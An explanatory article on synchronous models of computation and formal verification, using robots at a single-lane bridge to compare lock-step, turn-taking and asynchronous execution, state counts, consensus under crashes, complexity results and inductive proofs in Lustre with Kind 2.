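# Synchronous models of computation and the formal verification of large adaptive autonomous systems

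## What do synchronous, turn-taking and asynchronous execution mean?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a computer system meets its specification. Engineers apply it mainly where a mistake could kill people or lose a great deal of money, as in flight control software, railway signalling and microprocessors. Verification becomes much harder when many components run at the same time, because the outcome can then depend on the order in which they act, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly.

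Synchronous models of computation deal with this difficulty in the system's design, before any proof begins. In synchronous (or lock-step) execution, all components read their inputs, compute and update their state together, once per round. In turn-taking execution, one component moves at a time, in an order the designers fix. In asynchronous execution, each component moves at its own pace, and their steps can occur in any order. Separate computers on a network behave this way by default.

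### Components, states and properties

A component is a part of a system that takes inputs, remembers something and produces outputs. A robot's controller is one, and so is a thermostat. What the component remembers is its state: for the thermostat, perhaps the last temperature reading and whether the heating is on. A component is deterministic if its state and its input together fix what it does next. Benveniste, Caspi and colleagues, in *The Synchronous Languages 12 Years Later*, a survey from 2003, write one step of such a component as a function:

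(state, input) → (next state, output)

The global state of a system consists of the local states of all its components, together with any messages in transit. A transition system describes everything the system can do by listing the possible global states, the states in which the system may start, and the steps that lead from one state to another. If a state has several possible successors, a proof has to cover every branch. One path through the transition system is called a run, or trace.

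The number of possible global states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots with five local states each have up to 5¹⁰ global states, nearly ten million, and an eleventh robot multiplies that figure by five. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

A property is a statement about runs, and two kinds matter most. A safety property rules out something bad: two robots are never on a single-lane bridge together. A liveness property promises something good: a robot that waits at the bridge eventually crosses. The French computer scientist Gérard Berry, in *The Informatics of Time and Events*, his inaugural lecture of 2013 at the Collège de France, introduces the notation with the saying that after the rain comes the sun. In temporal logic, where □ stands for "always" and ◊ for "one day", the saying becomes □(Rain ⇒ ◊Sun). The two bridge properties look like this:

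- Safety: □ ¬(A on bridge ∧ B on bridge)
- Liveness: □ (A waiting ⇒ ◊ A across)

A designer needs both properties, since robots that never move satisfy the safety property. A short recording of a collision refutes the safety property, whatever happens afterwards, but no finite recording refutes the liveness property, because the robot might still cross later. The safety property here is also an invariant, a statement that holds in every reachable state.

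### Testing and proof

Berry contrasts testing, which checks a system only on the inputs somebody tries, with proof, which covers all possible cases. However, a proof is about a model of the system. If the model assumes that the bridge sensor works and the sensor is broken, the robots can collide even though the proof is correct.

Model checking automatically checks all reachable states or runs of a model against a stated property. If the property fails, the program can usually return a run that leads to the failure. Theorem proving instead builds a logical argument, often with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. Berry cites John Harrison at Intel, who used the proof assistant HOL to prove the Pentium's floating-point operators correct after a division bug in the chip had cost the company 475 million dollars.

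State explosion directly affects model checking. Zhang (2020), in *A Dynamic Logic for Verification of Synchronous Models based on Theorem Proving*, adds that methods that enumerate states have trouble dividing a large system into parts and verifying them separately. Theorem proving can follow the structure of the program. For example, to show that a statement ψ holds after a program that does either p or q, it is enough to prove that ψ holds after p and that it holds after q, without enumerating states. However, a person often has to find the proof, while model checking needs no such help once the model exists.

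### What "large", "adaptive" and "autonomous" add

Being large, adaptive and autonomous each makes a system harder to verify in a different way. A large system has many components and therefore many possible global states. The number of components often changes too, and a proof for ten robots doesn't automatically hold for eleven. Berry observes that the number of nodes in a computer network changes constantly, while the number of wings on an aeroplane should stay fixed.

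An adaptive component changes its own rule of behaviour. If it switches between modes that the designers listed in advance, such as "normal" and "low battery", they can treat the mode as part of the state, and the transition system grows but stays well defined. A component that learns is harder to verify because it may adopt rules that the designers did not list. A proof about its current rule does not apply to later rules unless the proof covers everything the component could learn.

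An autonomous system acts without an operator to approve each step and catch cases the designers missed. The proof must therefore hold for every input the environment can supply, except those its stated assumptions exclude.

### Two robots at a bridge

Two robots, A and B, approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each robot looks at the bridge and enters if it is free. Looking and entering are separate steps, with a short gap between them while the controller computes and the motors start.

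Each robot looks before it enters, so the four steps can occur in six orders under asynchronous execution. We assume that both robots arrive at about the same time and that crossing takes much longer than looking.

| Order of steps | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A looks, A enters, B looks | B sees A and waits |
| B looks, B enters, A looks | A sees B and waits |
| A looks, B looks, A enters, B enters | Collision |
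| A looks, B looks, B enters, A enters | Collision |
| B looks, A looks, A enters, B enters | Collision |
| B looks, A looks, B enters, A enters | Collision |

In the first two rows, the second robot calls off its entry, so only three steps remain. Four of the six orders end in a collision because both robots look before either enters. The probability of a crash can be much lower than four in six, because it depends on timing. If the gap between looking and entering lasts a few milliseconds and arrivals differ by seconds, the robots may cross safely for months. A test team can run the same scenario a thousand times without seeing a collision, then release the system with the fault still in it.

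Turn-taking execution removes the bad orders if each turn includes all the steps that must happen without interruption. Suppose A moves first and both looks and enters during its turn. When B's turn comes, B looks, sees A on the bridge and waits. If a turn covered only one step, A would look, B would look, A would enter and B would enter, which is the third row of the table. The drawback of turn-taking is that B has to wait for its turn even when A is nowhere near the bridge.

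Lock-step execution does not by itself prevent collisions. If both robots arrive in the same round, each reads the state of the world left by the previous round, finds the bridge free and enters, so they always collide. If B arrives a round later than A, B reads a state in which A is already on the bridge, so B always waits.

A bad rule is still unsafe under synchronous execution, but its failures are reproducible because the rounds in which the robots arrive completely determine the outcome. One test with simultaneous arrivals exposes the fault, and an engineer can replay it as often as necessary while working out a better rule that includes a way to break the tie.

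A rule that is safe in every asynchronous order is also safe at this bridge under turn-taking and lock-step, because the turn-taking schedules, A first or B first, are the top two rows of the table, and lock-step has the same outcome as the four rows below. The converse is false, since the simple rule is safe under turn-taking but unsafe under asynchronous execution. Anyone who proves a system correct under a particular schedule therefore has to make sure that the physical machines keep to it.

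### The synchronous hypothesis

Real machines need time to compute, but the synchronous hypothesis treats a reaction as instantaneous if it ends before the next input matters, so all components can be modelled as acting together. Berry describes the programmer as seeing an infinitely fast computer that stays idle until inputs arrive and then produces its outputs in zero time.

The idea is older than the languages that made it explicit. In a digital adding circuit, voltages take a fraction of a nanosecond to spread through the wires and gates, and the outputs may flicker before they settle. Logic designers ignore this and treat the circuit as a set of equations that hold at once. Berry points out that logic designers and circuit designers need to exchange one key number, the longest delay between any input and any output. As long as the clock period is longer than this delay, the equations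 describe the circuit accurately. Control engineers make the same simplification on paper. Berry (2018) remarks in *Résumé général du cours 2017-2018, « Esterel de A à Z »* that when they write zₜ = xₜ + zₜ₋₁, they leave out the time the addition takes.

The usual software implementation is a loop that reads the inputs, computes, writes the outputs and then waits. Benveniste and colleagues distinguish loops that start whenever an event arrives from loops that start at regular intervals. For both kinds, engineers have to check the hypothesis separately for each machine by calculating the computation's worst-case execution time and comparing it with the time available. If a robot controller reads its sensors every 20 milliseconds and its computation never takes longer than 6, the hypothesis holds. If the computation can take 25, the next inputs can arrive while the controller is still processing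 the old ones, and a proof about rounds no longer applies to the robot. Whether 20 milliseconds is short enough depends on the application. A robot moving at one metre per second travels two centimetres in that time, which is probably harmless at a bridge but might not be in surgery.

When reactions take zero time, a set of rules can have more than one solution, or none. In the bridge example, each robot read the state left by the previous round. Suppose instead that signals travel within the round, and each robot enters exactly when the other is not entering in that same instant. Then either A enters alone or B does, and the design does not determine which. A rule telling a single robot to enter exactly when no robot enters would have no solution, because both entering and staying out would violate it.

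Benveniste and colleagues explain that the three languages that grew out of the hypothesis, Esterel, Lustre and Signal, treat such circular dependencies differently. Lustre forbids them, so a variable may depend on its own past values but never on its present one. Esterel permits some programs that look circular, provided that every reaction has exactly one possible result, and checking this requires a demanding analysis by the compiler. Signal accepts the conditions as constraints. In Signal, several solutions mean that the design is unfinished and nondeterministic, though a program usually needs a single solution to run. Lustre's ban is the crudest rule and the easiest to check, and a delay of one round is enough to satisfy it.

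### Where the synchronous languages came from

Esterel began with a race for autonomous robot cars on an unknown track, organised by the French magazine *Micro Systèmes*. Berry told Schafer (2014), in *Entre recherche et industrie, langages et inter-section des sciences*, that his group at Sophia-Antipolis wanted to program its car by counting metres and turns of the wheels in the same way as seconds, found no language that allowed this, and invented one on paper. The group arrived at the assumption of an infinitely fast computer later, when it analysed that language. In Bantégnie and Berry (2002), *ESTEREL/SCADE*, Éric Bantégnie puts the creation of Esterel in 1984, while Berry dates the project from 1982. Two other French teams, also mixing computer scientists with control engineers, arrived at the same ideas in the same years. Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs developed Lustre in Grenoble,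 and Albert Benveniste and Paul Le Guernic developed Signal in Rennes. In Berry's example of an aircraft, Esterel suits the stages of lowering the landing gear, where the system keeps changing state, Lustre suits the laws that steer the plane, and Signal suits subtle signal processing.

Other computer scientists long regarded the approach as heresy. According to Berry, most of them equated parallel computation with asynchronous execution and accepted unpredictable ordering as a consequence. He concedes that synchrony applies less widely than asynchrony, but he sees no conflict between the two, because a synchronous controller can command a robot's asynchronous parts.

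### Synchronous messages are something else

The word "synchronous" has a second use in computing, which causes confusion. In synchronous message passing, or a rendezvous, a sender waits until the receiver is ready, and the two complete the exchange together. Caspi's *Synchronous Programming in Control* lists CSP, Occam and Ada's tasking facility among its examples of programming that combines communication with synchronisation in this general way. A rendezvous synchronises two components only while they exchange a message. Every component otherwise runs at its own pace, so the system as a whole still executes asynchronously.

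Suppose that a bridge keeper deals with one robot at a time, and that each robot must complete a rendezvous with the keeper before entering the bridge and another on leaving. The robots cannot collide, but nothing determines which one the keeper serves first, so two trials with identical arrivals can end with different robots on the bridge. Lock-step execution, by contrast, does not require a rendezvous, because the robots share a round even if they never exchange a message.

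## How much of the difficulty of concurrency does a fixed schedule remove?

The four steps of the two robots at the bridge can occur in six orders, and larger systems have far more. Take five deterministic components that never interact, and let each carry out four steps and then stop. Under asynchronous execution, the number of ways to merge the twenty steps into one sequence, while keeping each component's own steps in order, is

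20! / (4!)⁵ = 305,540,235,000

Testing every possible order of the five components' steps would take three and a half days at a million orders per second. Adding a sixth component of the same kind would increase that to about a century.

### Counting states instead of orders

Model checkers have far fewer cases to examine than this, because they examine states, and many orders pass through the same states. Each component has completed zero to four steps, so the five together have 5⁵ = 3,125 global states. If the components take turns in a fixed order, the total number of steps completed determines the global state, so there are only 21 states. If they run in lock-step, all five have always completed the same number of steps, so there are only 5.

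| Execution | n components with k steps each | Five components, four steps | Six components, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | (k + 1)ⁿ | 3,125 | 15,625 |
| Turn-taking | nk + 1 | 21 | 25 |
| Lock-step | k + 1 | 5 | 5 |

The many possible orders still make extra work for a model checker, because it reaches the same state by several routes. In the asynchronous version of the example, 12,500 steps connect the 3,125 states, so the checker reaches each state four times on average. *State-Space Caching Revisited* (Godefroid, Holzmann and Pirottin, 1995) reports similar ratios, from 2.6 to 3.5 steps per state, in models of four real protocols. The model of a file transfer protocol, for instance, had 409,257 states and 1,180,522 steps.

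To avoid repeating work, the program must store the states it has already visited, and it usually runs out of memory before it runs out of time. It can save memory by storing only the path it is currently exploring, but then each time it returns to a state, it explores everything reachable from that state again. For the five components, it would work through all 305 billion orders. Godefroid and colleagues avoid much of this repetition by skipping orders that differ only in the sequence of independent steps. This idea, from partial-order reduction, reduces the advantage that synchronous systems have in verification.

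The example makes a fixed schedule look more useful than it is. Since the components never interact, an engineer could ignore the schedule and verify each component separately, checking 25 states in total. The choice of schedule starts to matter when the components affect each other, usually by exchanging messages.

### What messages, delays and clocks add

*On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (Brand and Zafiropulo, 1983) gave the standard model of components that communicate asynchronously. Each component is a finite-state machine, and each pair of machines has a channel in each direction. The channels deliver messages in the order they were sent, but delivery can take any length of time. Messages in transit are part of the global state, so every channel can multiply the number of global states.

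Five components have twenty such channels. Even if each channel can hold only one message, and there is only one kind of message, the channels have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of contents. Combined with the 3,125 combinations of local states, this allows at most about 3.3 billion states for the whole system. A real design reaches only some of these, because a message can be in transit only after its sender has reached the point of sending it.

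Lock-step execution removes this factor. *TTA and PALS* (Steiner and Rushby, 2011) formalises a synchronous model in which each round has two phases. Every component first sends messages that depend on its current state, then computes its new state from that state and the messages it has received. No message is in transit between rounds, so the local states together make up the whole global state.

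Variable delays can make the asynchronous count larger if a component uses a time-out, because the model then has to record how long each message has been travelling. If no component measures time, the count above already covers variable delays, since it lets each message arrive at any moment. Suppose that a component does use a time-out, messages take at most five milliseconds, and the model counts in whole milliseconds. A one-place channel is then either empty or holds a message aged zero to five milliseconds, which makes seven possibilities, and twenty channels have 7²⁰ combinations, or roughly 80 quadrillion.

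Clock skew adds a further factor, because machines can disagree about which round is current. In an example from Steiner and Rushby, two machines observe the same event close to the start of a round, and the one with the slightly faster clock assigns it to the new round while the other assigns it to the old one. If five clocks never differ by more than one tick, there are 31 patterns of which clocks are ahead, and an accurate model of the machines has to include them all.

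Some of the extra states contain real errors. In Brand and Zafiropulo's example, a user can send a request to a server and wait for the result, while an idle server that detects a fault can send an alarm and wait for an acknowledgement. If the request and the alarm cross, each side receives a message the design has no rule for. Adding rules to accept the two messages makes things worse, because both sides then wait forever. This deadlock can still occur under lock-step execution, since the user and the server can both send in the same round. Taking turns prevents it, provided each message arrives before the receiver's turn and the receiver deals with it before sending anything.

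### Queues without a limit

The counts so far assumed a limit on the number of messages in a channel. Brand and Zafiropulo set no limit, so when a component sends faster than its partner reads, the queue can grow without limit, and a system of finite-state components has infinitely many global states. Physical channels are finite, but Brand and Zafiropulo argue that the real limit may be too large to help with the analysis, and that a protocol should work over channels of different capacities.

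Without a limit, no algorithm can determine, for every protocol in the model, whether a given message can ever arrive while its receiver is in a given state, or whether the system can deadlock. The 1983 paper states the theorem and the idea behind it, and the full proof is in a companion work.

A queue can serve as the memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which consists of a finite controller and an unlimited tape. One component acts as the controller. It sends the contents of the tape, symbol by symbol, to a second component, which sends every symbol straight back. A marker among the symbols shows the position the machine is reading. To carry out one step, the controller receives the returning symbols and sends them out again, changing only the ones next to the marker. If the machine halts, the controller sends a special message. An algorithm that could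 always determine whether this message ever arrives would therefore determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

This construction needs only a single component with a channel to itself, as Herbreteau and Sutre note in *Decidable Topologies for Communicating Systems*. They also report that reachability is decidable exactly when the channels, drawn as lines without arrows, form no loop. It is therefore decidable for a chain of components that only pass messages down the line. Feedback, which is common in autonomous systems, can make it undecidable when the queues are unlimited.

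In a lock-step system of n components with s local states each, there are at most sⁿ global states, so an exhaustive search always ends, at least in principle. It ends because memory is bounded, and lock-step timing contributes only by keeping messages from piling up between components, since each message arrives in the round in which it is sent. An asynchronous system is therefore also finite if its queues hold at most ten messages, and a lock-step system can have infinitely many states if a component keeps an ever-growing list. The designers of an asynchronous protocol have to establish a limit on queue length separately, and Brand and Zafiropulo point out that no algorithm can always determine whether one exists. A common compromise is to check all the states in which the queues stay below some chosen length, which leaves open what happens beyond it.

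### Agreement when a component can crash

Suppose three robots have to agree on which of two bridges to use, numbered 0 and 1, and each starts with a preference. Computer scientists call this problem consensus. Every working robot must eventually choose a bridge, all of them must choose the same one, and if all the robots start with the same preference, they must choose it. When nothing fails, the robots can exchange preferences and take the majority.

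Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus under asynchronous execution if even one component may crash without warning. The network in their model delivers every message exactly once but can take arbitrarily long to do so, and the components have no synchronised clocks and no way of detecting a crash. A robot waiting for a silent partner therefore can't tell whether the partner has crashed or is just slow.

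Fischer and colleagues call a situation bivalent when both outcomes are still possible. They prove that an unlucky order of steps can keep the system in bivalent situations forever.

1. At least one starting situation is bivalent. Suppose instead that the starting preferences always fixed the outcome. Some starts lead to 0 and others to 1, and by changing one preference at a time we can get from one sort to the other. So there must be two starts that differ in a single robot's preference and lead to different outcomes. Now let that robot crash before it does anything. The other robots receive the same messages in both cases and choose the same value, which is a contradiction.
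2. The system can stay bivalent while still carrying out any particular step that is due, such as robot A receiving a certain message. If it couldn't, there would be two situations, one step apart, in which A's receiving the message settles the outcome as 0 in one and as 1 in the other. If the step between them belongs to another robot, the two steps can occur in either order with the same result, so a system already committed to 0 could still end in 1. If the step belongs to A, let A stop. The other robots eventually have to choose without it. But A might only be slow, and when it resumes, either outcome could follow, although the others have already chosen.
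3. Repeat the second argument, serving the robots in rotation and delivering the oldest messages first. Every robot keeps working, every message arrives, and the robots never choose.

Surprisingly, no robot crashes in this endless run. Any one robot might have crashed, so the others must be able to choose without it, and that requirement is enough to let an unlucky order of events keep them from ever choosing.

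Fischer and colleagues caution that their result does not make consensus unsolvable in practice. They take it as a reason to add realistic timing assumptions or to accept protocols that finish with probability 1. Designers who do neither can guarantee that their robots will never disagree, but not that they will always reach a decision.

In lock-step execution, a message missing at the end of a round shows that its sender has crashed. Aspnes, in *Synchronous agreement*, describes a simple protocol called flooding, which lets robots reach agreement in f + 1 rounds despite up to f crashes. Each robot keeps a list of the preferences it has received, sends the whole list to everyone in each round, and adds whatever arrives. After the last round, every robot applies the same rule to its list, such as taking the preference of the robot whose name comes first alphabetically.

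Suppose A prefers 0, B and C prefer 1, and A crashes in the first round after its message has reached B but not C. B's list now has three entries and C's has two. If they chose now, B would choose 0 and C would choose 1. In the second round, B passes A's preference on to C, and both choose 0. In general, if f robots crash, at least one of f + 1 rounds has no crash. After that round, all surviving robots have the same list, and no later crash can make the lists differ.

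The extra round is unavoidable. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, proved that f rounds are too few whenever there are at least f + 2 components. This holds even if the components sign their messages and the faulty ones only fail to pass messages on. Aspnes proves the version for crashes with a chain of small changes, which is short enough to fit in a paragraph for three robots and one possible crash.

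Suppose one round were enough. If all three robots prefer 0 and none crashes, they choose 0. If A instead crashes while sending, so that its message reaches C but not B, C receives the same messages as before and still chooses 0, so B must too. If A's message to C is also lost, B receives the same messages as before, so both choose 0 again. A now sends nothing, so changing its preference from 0 to 1 doesn't affect the others. A's two messages can then be restored one at a time. Each time, one of the other robots receives the same messages as before and still chooses 0, so every working robot must choose 0. Repeating these steps for B and then C leads to a case where all three robots prefer 1 and none crashes, yet they choose 0. This breaks the rule that they must follow a unanimous preference.

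With more rounds, a robot that missed a message could tell the others later, so that robot has to crash too for the argument to work. Hiding a difference takes about one crash per round, so f crashes can hide it for f rounds but not for f + 1.

The delay can be noticeable in a large team. If a hundred robots must tolerate 33 crashes, they need 34 rounds to agree in the worst case, or 0.68 seconds with rounds of 20 milliseconds. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, randomised protocols can agree in a constant expected number of rounds. Runs of f + 1 rounds, where f is the number of crashes tolerated, still exist but become exponentially unlikely.

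Some failures remain hard to manage even with a common schedule. Aspnes notes that if faulty components can send false messages, agreement in f + 1 rounds requires fewer than a third of the components to be faulty. A greater worry for robots that communicate by radio is that a single crash can prevent lock-step consensus if it moves from one component to another. Decentralized Thoughts (2024) uses the argument behind the asynchronous impossibility result to prove that every protocol that tolerates such a moving failure has an endless run. Besides synchronous rounds, the f + 1 guarantee therefore also requires crashed components to stay crashed.

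Lock-step machines can reach consensus despite a crash and asynchronous ones can't, so no software can turn a fully asynchronous network into a lock-step system that tolerates crashes. Steiner and Rushby draw this conclusion and infer that the network must guarantee an upper limit on message delays between working machines. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* adds a limit on how much faster one processor can run than another, and cites proofs that tolerating even one fault requires both limits. If a message takes longer than the delay limit, its recipients will treat the working robot that sent it as crashed.

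### Where lock-step is no easier

The five components of the counting example needed only five states in lock-step because they all advance along the same short path. With other deterministic components, lock-step can save nothing. Suppose five counters repeat every 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps. In lock-step, they return to their starting position together only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 rounds, having passed through every combination of their values. Asynchronous execution reaches the same 2,310 combinations. Turn-taking has 11,550 states, five times as many, because the state must also include whose turn it is.

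Complexity theory confirms that this is a general problem. A decision problem belongs to the class PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The hardest problems in the class are PSPACE-complete, which means that every other PSPACE problem can be translated efficiently into any of them. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem, and few computer scientists expect one.

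In 1977, Dexter Kozen asked whether, given a list of finite machines that all read the same sequence of letters, one letter at a time, some sequence makes every machine accept. This is a reachability question about a lock-step system whose components all receive the same input in each round. According to *On the Intersection of Finite Automata* (2009), Kozen proved the problem PSPACE-complete when the number of machines is arbitrary. For k machines with n states each, the obvious algorithm searches up to nᵏ combinations of states. The 2009 article examines what would follow from an algorithm with a substantially smaller exponent, and expresses the hope that one exists.

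The problem is so hard because a row of m components running in lock-step can simulate any computer with m cells of memory. Each component stores the contents of one cell and, if the computer is working at that cell, the current state of the computer's controller. In every round, each component updates its state based on its neighbours' states, and together these updates carry out one step of the computation. The row therefore reaches a state marked "finished" exactly when the program finishes. Although the components are small and deterministic, the run can be exponentially long in m, and a general polynomial-time method for predicting such runs would solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

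Updating components one at a time in a fixed order does not make analysis easier either, because the components can imitate a lock-step round by going through the order twice, computing their new values on the first pass and adopting them on the second. In *Analysis Problems for Sequential Dynamical Systems and Communicating State Machines*, Barrett, Hunt and colleagues study reachability for very simple systems whose components each hold a single bit and update in a fixed order. *On Complexity of Counting Fixed Point Configurations* defines the lock-step counterpart, in which all the bits update in parallel, and notes that lower bounds on difficulty for such simple systems carry over to more general communicating machines.

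Verifying finite asynchronous systems with bounded queues is also in PSPACE, since a search needs to keep only the current global state in memory. A fixed schedule therefore doesn't move verification into an easier complexity class in the worst case, though it can still greatly reduce the work of verifying a particular design.

Data is the most common reason why a lock-step model remains large. Suppose that each of the five components with four steps also stores the latest reading of an eight-bit temperature sensor. The readings have 256⁵ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Lock-step execution still reduces the number of combined positions by a factor of 625, from 3,125 to 5, but it doesn't reduce the number of combined readings. Engineers have to do that in another way, for instance by replacing the exact temperature with "too cold", "normal" or "too hot", which leaves 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

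### Ten components with three choices each

Most of the components so far had only one possible next step. When components have several, lock-step execution can make part of the analysis harder by giving each state many more successors. Suppose each of ten robots can turn left, turn right or go straight on. In lock-step, all ten move at once, so a single state has up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 successors. Under asynchronous execution, one robot moves at a time, so the state has up to 30. Under turn-taking it has up to 3, because the schedule determines which robot moves.

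The small numbers for asynchronous execution and turn-taking are misleading because each step moves only one robot. A fairer comparison lets every robot move exactly once. If the robots' choices don't depend on what the others have just done, all three forms of execution lead to the same 59,049 final combinations, but with different numbers of intermediate states.

| Execution | Successors of the first state | States until all have moved | Steps between those states |
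|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-step | 59,049 | 59,050 | 59,049 |
| Turn-taking | 3 | 88,573 | 88,572 |
| Asynchronous | 30 | 1,048,576 | 7,864,320 |

The asynchronous figure is 4¹⁰ because each robot has either not moved yet or made one of three moves. Lock-step has the fewest states overall, but it produces them all in one step. With twenty robots, a program that lists successors individually would have to list about 3.5 billion to finish the first round. Turn-taking would let it follow one branch to the end and perhaps find an error early, although a proof of safety would still have to cover every branch.

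Symbolic model checking avoids the list by representing a set of states as a formula and computing the successors of the whole set in one operation. Describing the 59,049 successors this way takes only thirty entries, one for each of the three possible moves of the ten robots. A lock-step round translates naturally into a formula that joins the rules of all the components with *and*, whereas an asynchronous step needs an *or*, with one alternative for each component that might move while the rest stand still. Lock-step also needs fewer successor computations. The five components with four steps each reach their last state after four rounds, compared with twenty steps in the asynchronous version.

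How well symbolic verification works depends on the size of the formulas. Many symbolic tools use binary decision diagrams, which test the bits of a state one after another and merge branches that continue in the same way. For example, a diagram that checks whether two ten-bit registers are equal contains about thirty tests if it alternates between the registers, comparing one pair of bits at a time. If it tests the whole first register before the second, it has to distinguish 1,024 possible values at the halfway point. Good tools therefore search for a favourable order, but some functions don't have one. The diagram for the middle bits of a product of two binary numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order.

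Symbolic methods tend to fail when the components' states depend closely on each other. If each of thirty robots may be in any of thirty charging bays, the set of possible states is enormous but has a short description. If no two robots may share a bay, a decision diagram that goes through the robots one by one has to keep track of which bays are already full. After fifteen robots, there are 155,117,520 possible sets of full bays. The rule restricts where the robots can be, regardless of the order in which they got there, so the diagram is just as large when they move in lock-step.

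## How is a property of a synchronous design proved?

The decision diagram for thirty robots in thirty charging bays is so large because it describes every reachable state. Proof by induction shows that a property holds in the first round and that no later round can break it, without working out which states the system can reach. Synchronous designs suit this method because a single formula covers everything that can happen in a round.

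### From a Lustre program to one formula

In Lustre, every variable is a stream, an infinite sequence with one value per round. Benveniste and colleagues explain the two operators that deal with time: *pre x* is the value x had in the previous round, and *a -> b* equals a in the first round and b in all later ones. Champion, Mebsout and colleagues (2016), in *The Kind 2 Model Checker*, use both in a component that adds up its inputs:

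`s = x + (0 -> pre s)`

If the inputs are 3, 1, 4 and 1, the outputs are 3, 4, 8 and 9. The line is an equation that holds in every round, so a programmer can write a program's equations in any order.

Kind 2, an open-source model checker from the University of Iowa, turns such a program into two formulas. The formula I describes the first round, and the transition relation T relates the variables in one round to the same variables in the next, which are marked with a prime. For the adder, I is s = x and T is s′ = x′ + s. A program with a thousand equations still has one transition relation, made up of a thousand conditions joined by *and*.

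Engineers can write the property in Lustre too. *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) describes synchronous observers, components that read a design's inputs and outputs and compute a Boolean value that should always be true. An observer can store information from earlier rounds, so it can express properties such as "if every input so far was positive, the total is positive". The model checker then only has to prove that the observer's output is true in every reachable state. The same observer can also run during testing and raise an alarm when its output becomes false.

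An invariant P is inductive if it passes two checks:

- Base: I(s) ⇒ P(s)
- Step: P(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ P(s′)

The adder's property passes both checks. The first total equals the first input, so it is positive if that input is. If a total and the next input are both positive, then the next total, which is their sum, is also positive.

### A proof for the bridge

The simple bridge rule failed in lock-step because two robots that arrived together both found the bridge free. A better rule gives one of them priority, so we now number the robots 1 and 2. Each robot is away, waiting or on the bridge. A waiting robot enters if the other is not on the bridge, but if both are waiting, only robot 1 enters. Robot 2 can therefore enter only when robot 1 is away. In Lustre, the rule looks like this:

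```
r1 = Away -> if pre r1 = Away then (if arrive1 then Waiting else Away)
             else if pre r1 = Waiting then (if pre r2 = Bridge then Waiting else Bridge)
             else (if leave1 then Away else Bridge);
r2 = Away -> if pre r2 = Away then (if arrive2 then Waiting else Away)
             else if pre r2 = Waiting then (if pre r1 = Away then Bridge else Waiting)
             else (if leave2 then Away else Bridge);
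ok = not (r1 = Bridge and r2 = Bridge);
```

The base check passes because both robots start away. For the step, we look at everything that can happen in one round from each of the eight combinations in which the robots are not both on the bridge.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | What happens in the round | Robot 1 afterwards | Robot 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away | Away | Either may arrive | Away or waiting | Away or waiting |
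| Away | Waiting | 2 enters, 1 may arrive | Away or waiting | On bridge |
| Away | On bridge | 1 may arrive, 2 may leave | Away or waiting | On bridge or away |
| Waiting | Away | 1 enters, 2 may arrive | On bridge | Away or waiting |
| Waiting | Waiting | 1 enters, 2 keeps waiting | On bridge | Waiting |
| Waiting | On bridge | 1 keeps waiting, 2 may leave | Waiting | On bridge or away |
| On bridge | Away | 1 may leave, 2 may arrive | On bridge or away | Away or waiting |
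| On bridge | Waiting | 1 may leave, 2 keeps waiting | On bridge or away | Waiting |

No row allows both robots to be on the bridge afterwards, so the property is inductive and the proof is complete.

The rule is also fair to robot 2. When robot 1 leaves the bridge, it is away for at least one round, and robot 2, if waiting, enters in the next round. If no crossing takes more than c rounds, a waiting robot enters within c + 2 rounds. With a fixed limit, this guarantee is a safety property, so an observer that counts rounds can check it.

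The same rule fails under asynchronous execution. Suppose robot 2 is waiting, reads that robot 1 is away and decides to enter, but its motors are slow to start. Robot 1 arrives, reads that robot 2 is still waiting and enters. Robot 2 then enters too, based on its old reading, and the robots collide.

A reading that is one round too old can put both robots on the bridge at once. Suppose robot 1 is on the bridge in round 1, away in round 2 and waiting again in round 3, while robot 2 waits throughout. In round 4, robot 1 enters because robot 2 is waiting, and robot 2 enters because its late reading shows robot 1 still away, as it was in round 2. With an up-to-date reading, robot 2 would have entered in round 3 and robot 1 would have waited. The proof therefore applies to the physical robots only if their hardware and network keep to the synchronous rounds it assumes.

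### True properties that are not inductive

The bridge property passed the step check by itself, but not every true property does. Suppose the designers add a maintenance override. While it is on, an engineer's command sends a waiting robot 2 onto the bridge without checking that the bridge is clear. The override is off at the start and nothing in the design switches it on, so the robots still never collide.

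Induction now fails because the step check covers every state that satisfies the property, including states the system can never reach. In one such state, robot 1 is on the bridge, robot 2 is waiting and the override is on. The property holds there, but one command leads to a collision. This state is called a counterexample to induction. It shows that the proof needs more information, but it doesn't show that the design is wrong.

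One remedy is k-induction, which assumes that the property has held for k rounds in a row. The base case checks the first k rounds of every run. The step case checks that any k consecutive rounds that satisfy the property lead to another round that satisfies it:

P(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ P(s₂) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ) ∧ T(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ⇒ P(sₖ₊₁)

Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. The manual of Kind 2 (2026) gives an example of two counters that should always have the same output. One stores a number and the other stores two bits, and each outputs "true" every fourth round unless someone resets it. Ordinary induction fails because two counters that are out of step can agree for a few rounds before they differ. But they must differ at least once in any four consecutive rounds, so a long enough run of agreement shows that the counters are in step. Kind 2 proves the property at k = 5.

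This doesn't help with the override. Robot 1 can stay on the bridge for any number of rounds while robot 2 waits with the override on, and then the command arrives, so the property is not k-inductive for any k. Kind 2 has an option to ignore paths that return to an earlier state, which would solve the problem here. There are only eight safe combinations of positions with the override on, so k = 9 is enough. In a large design, though, the longest path without a repeated state can be far too long to check.

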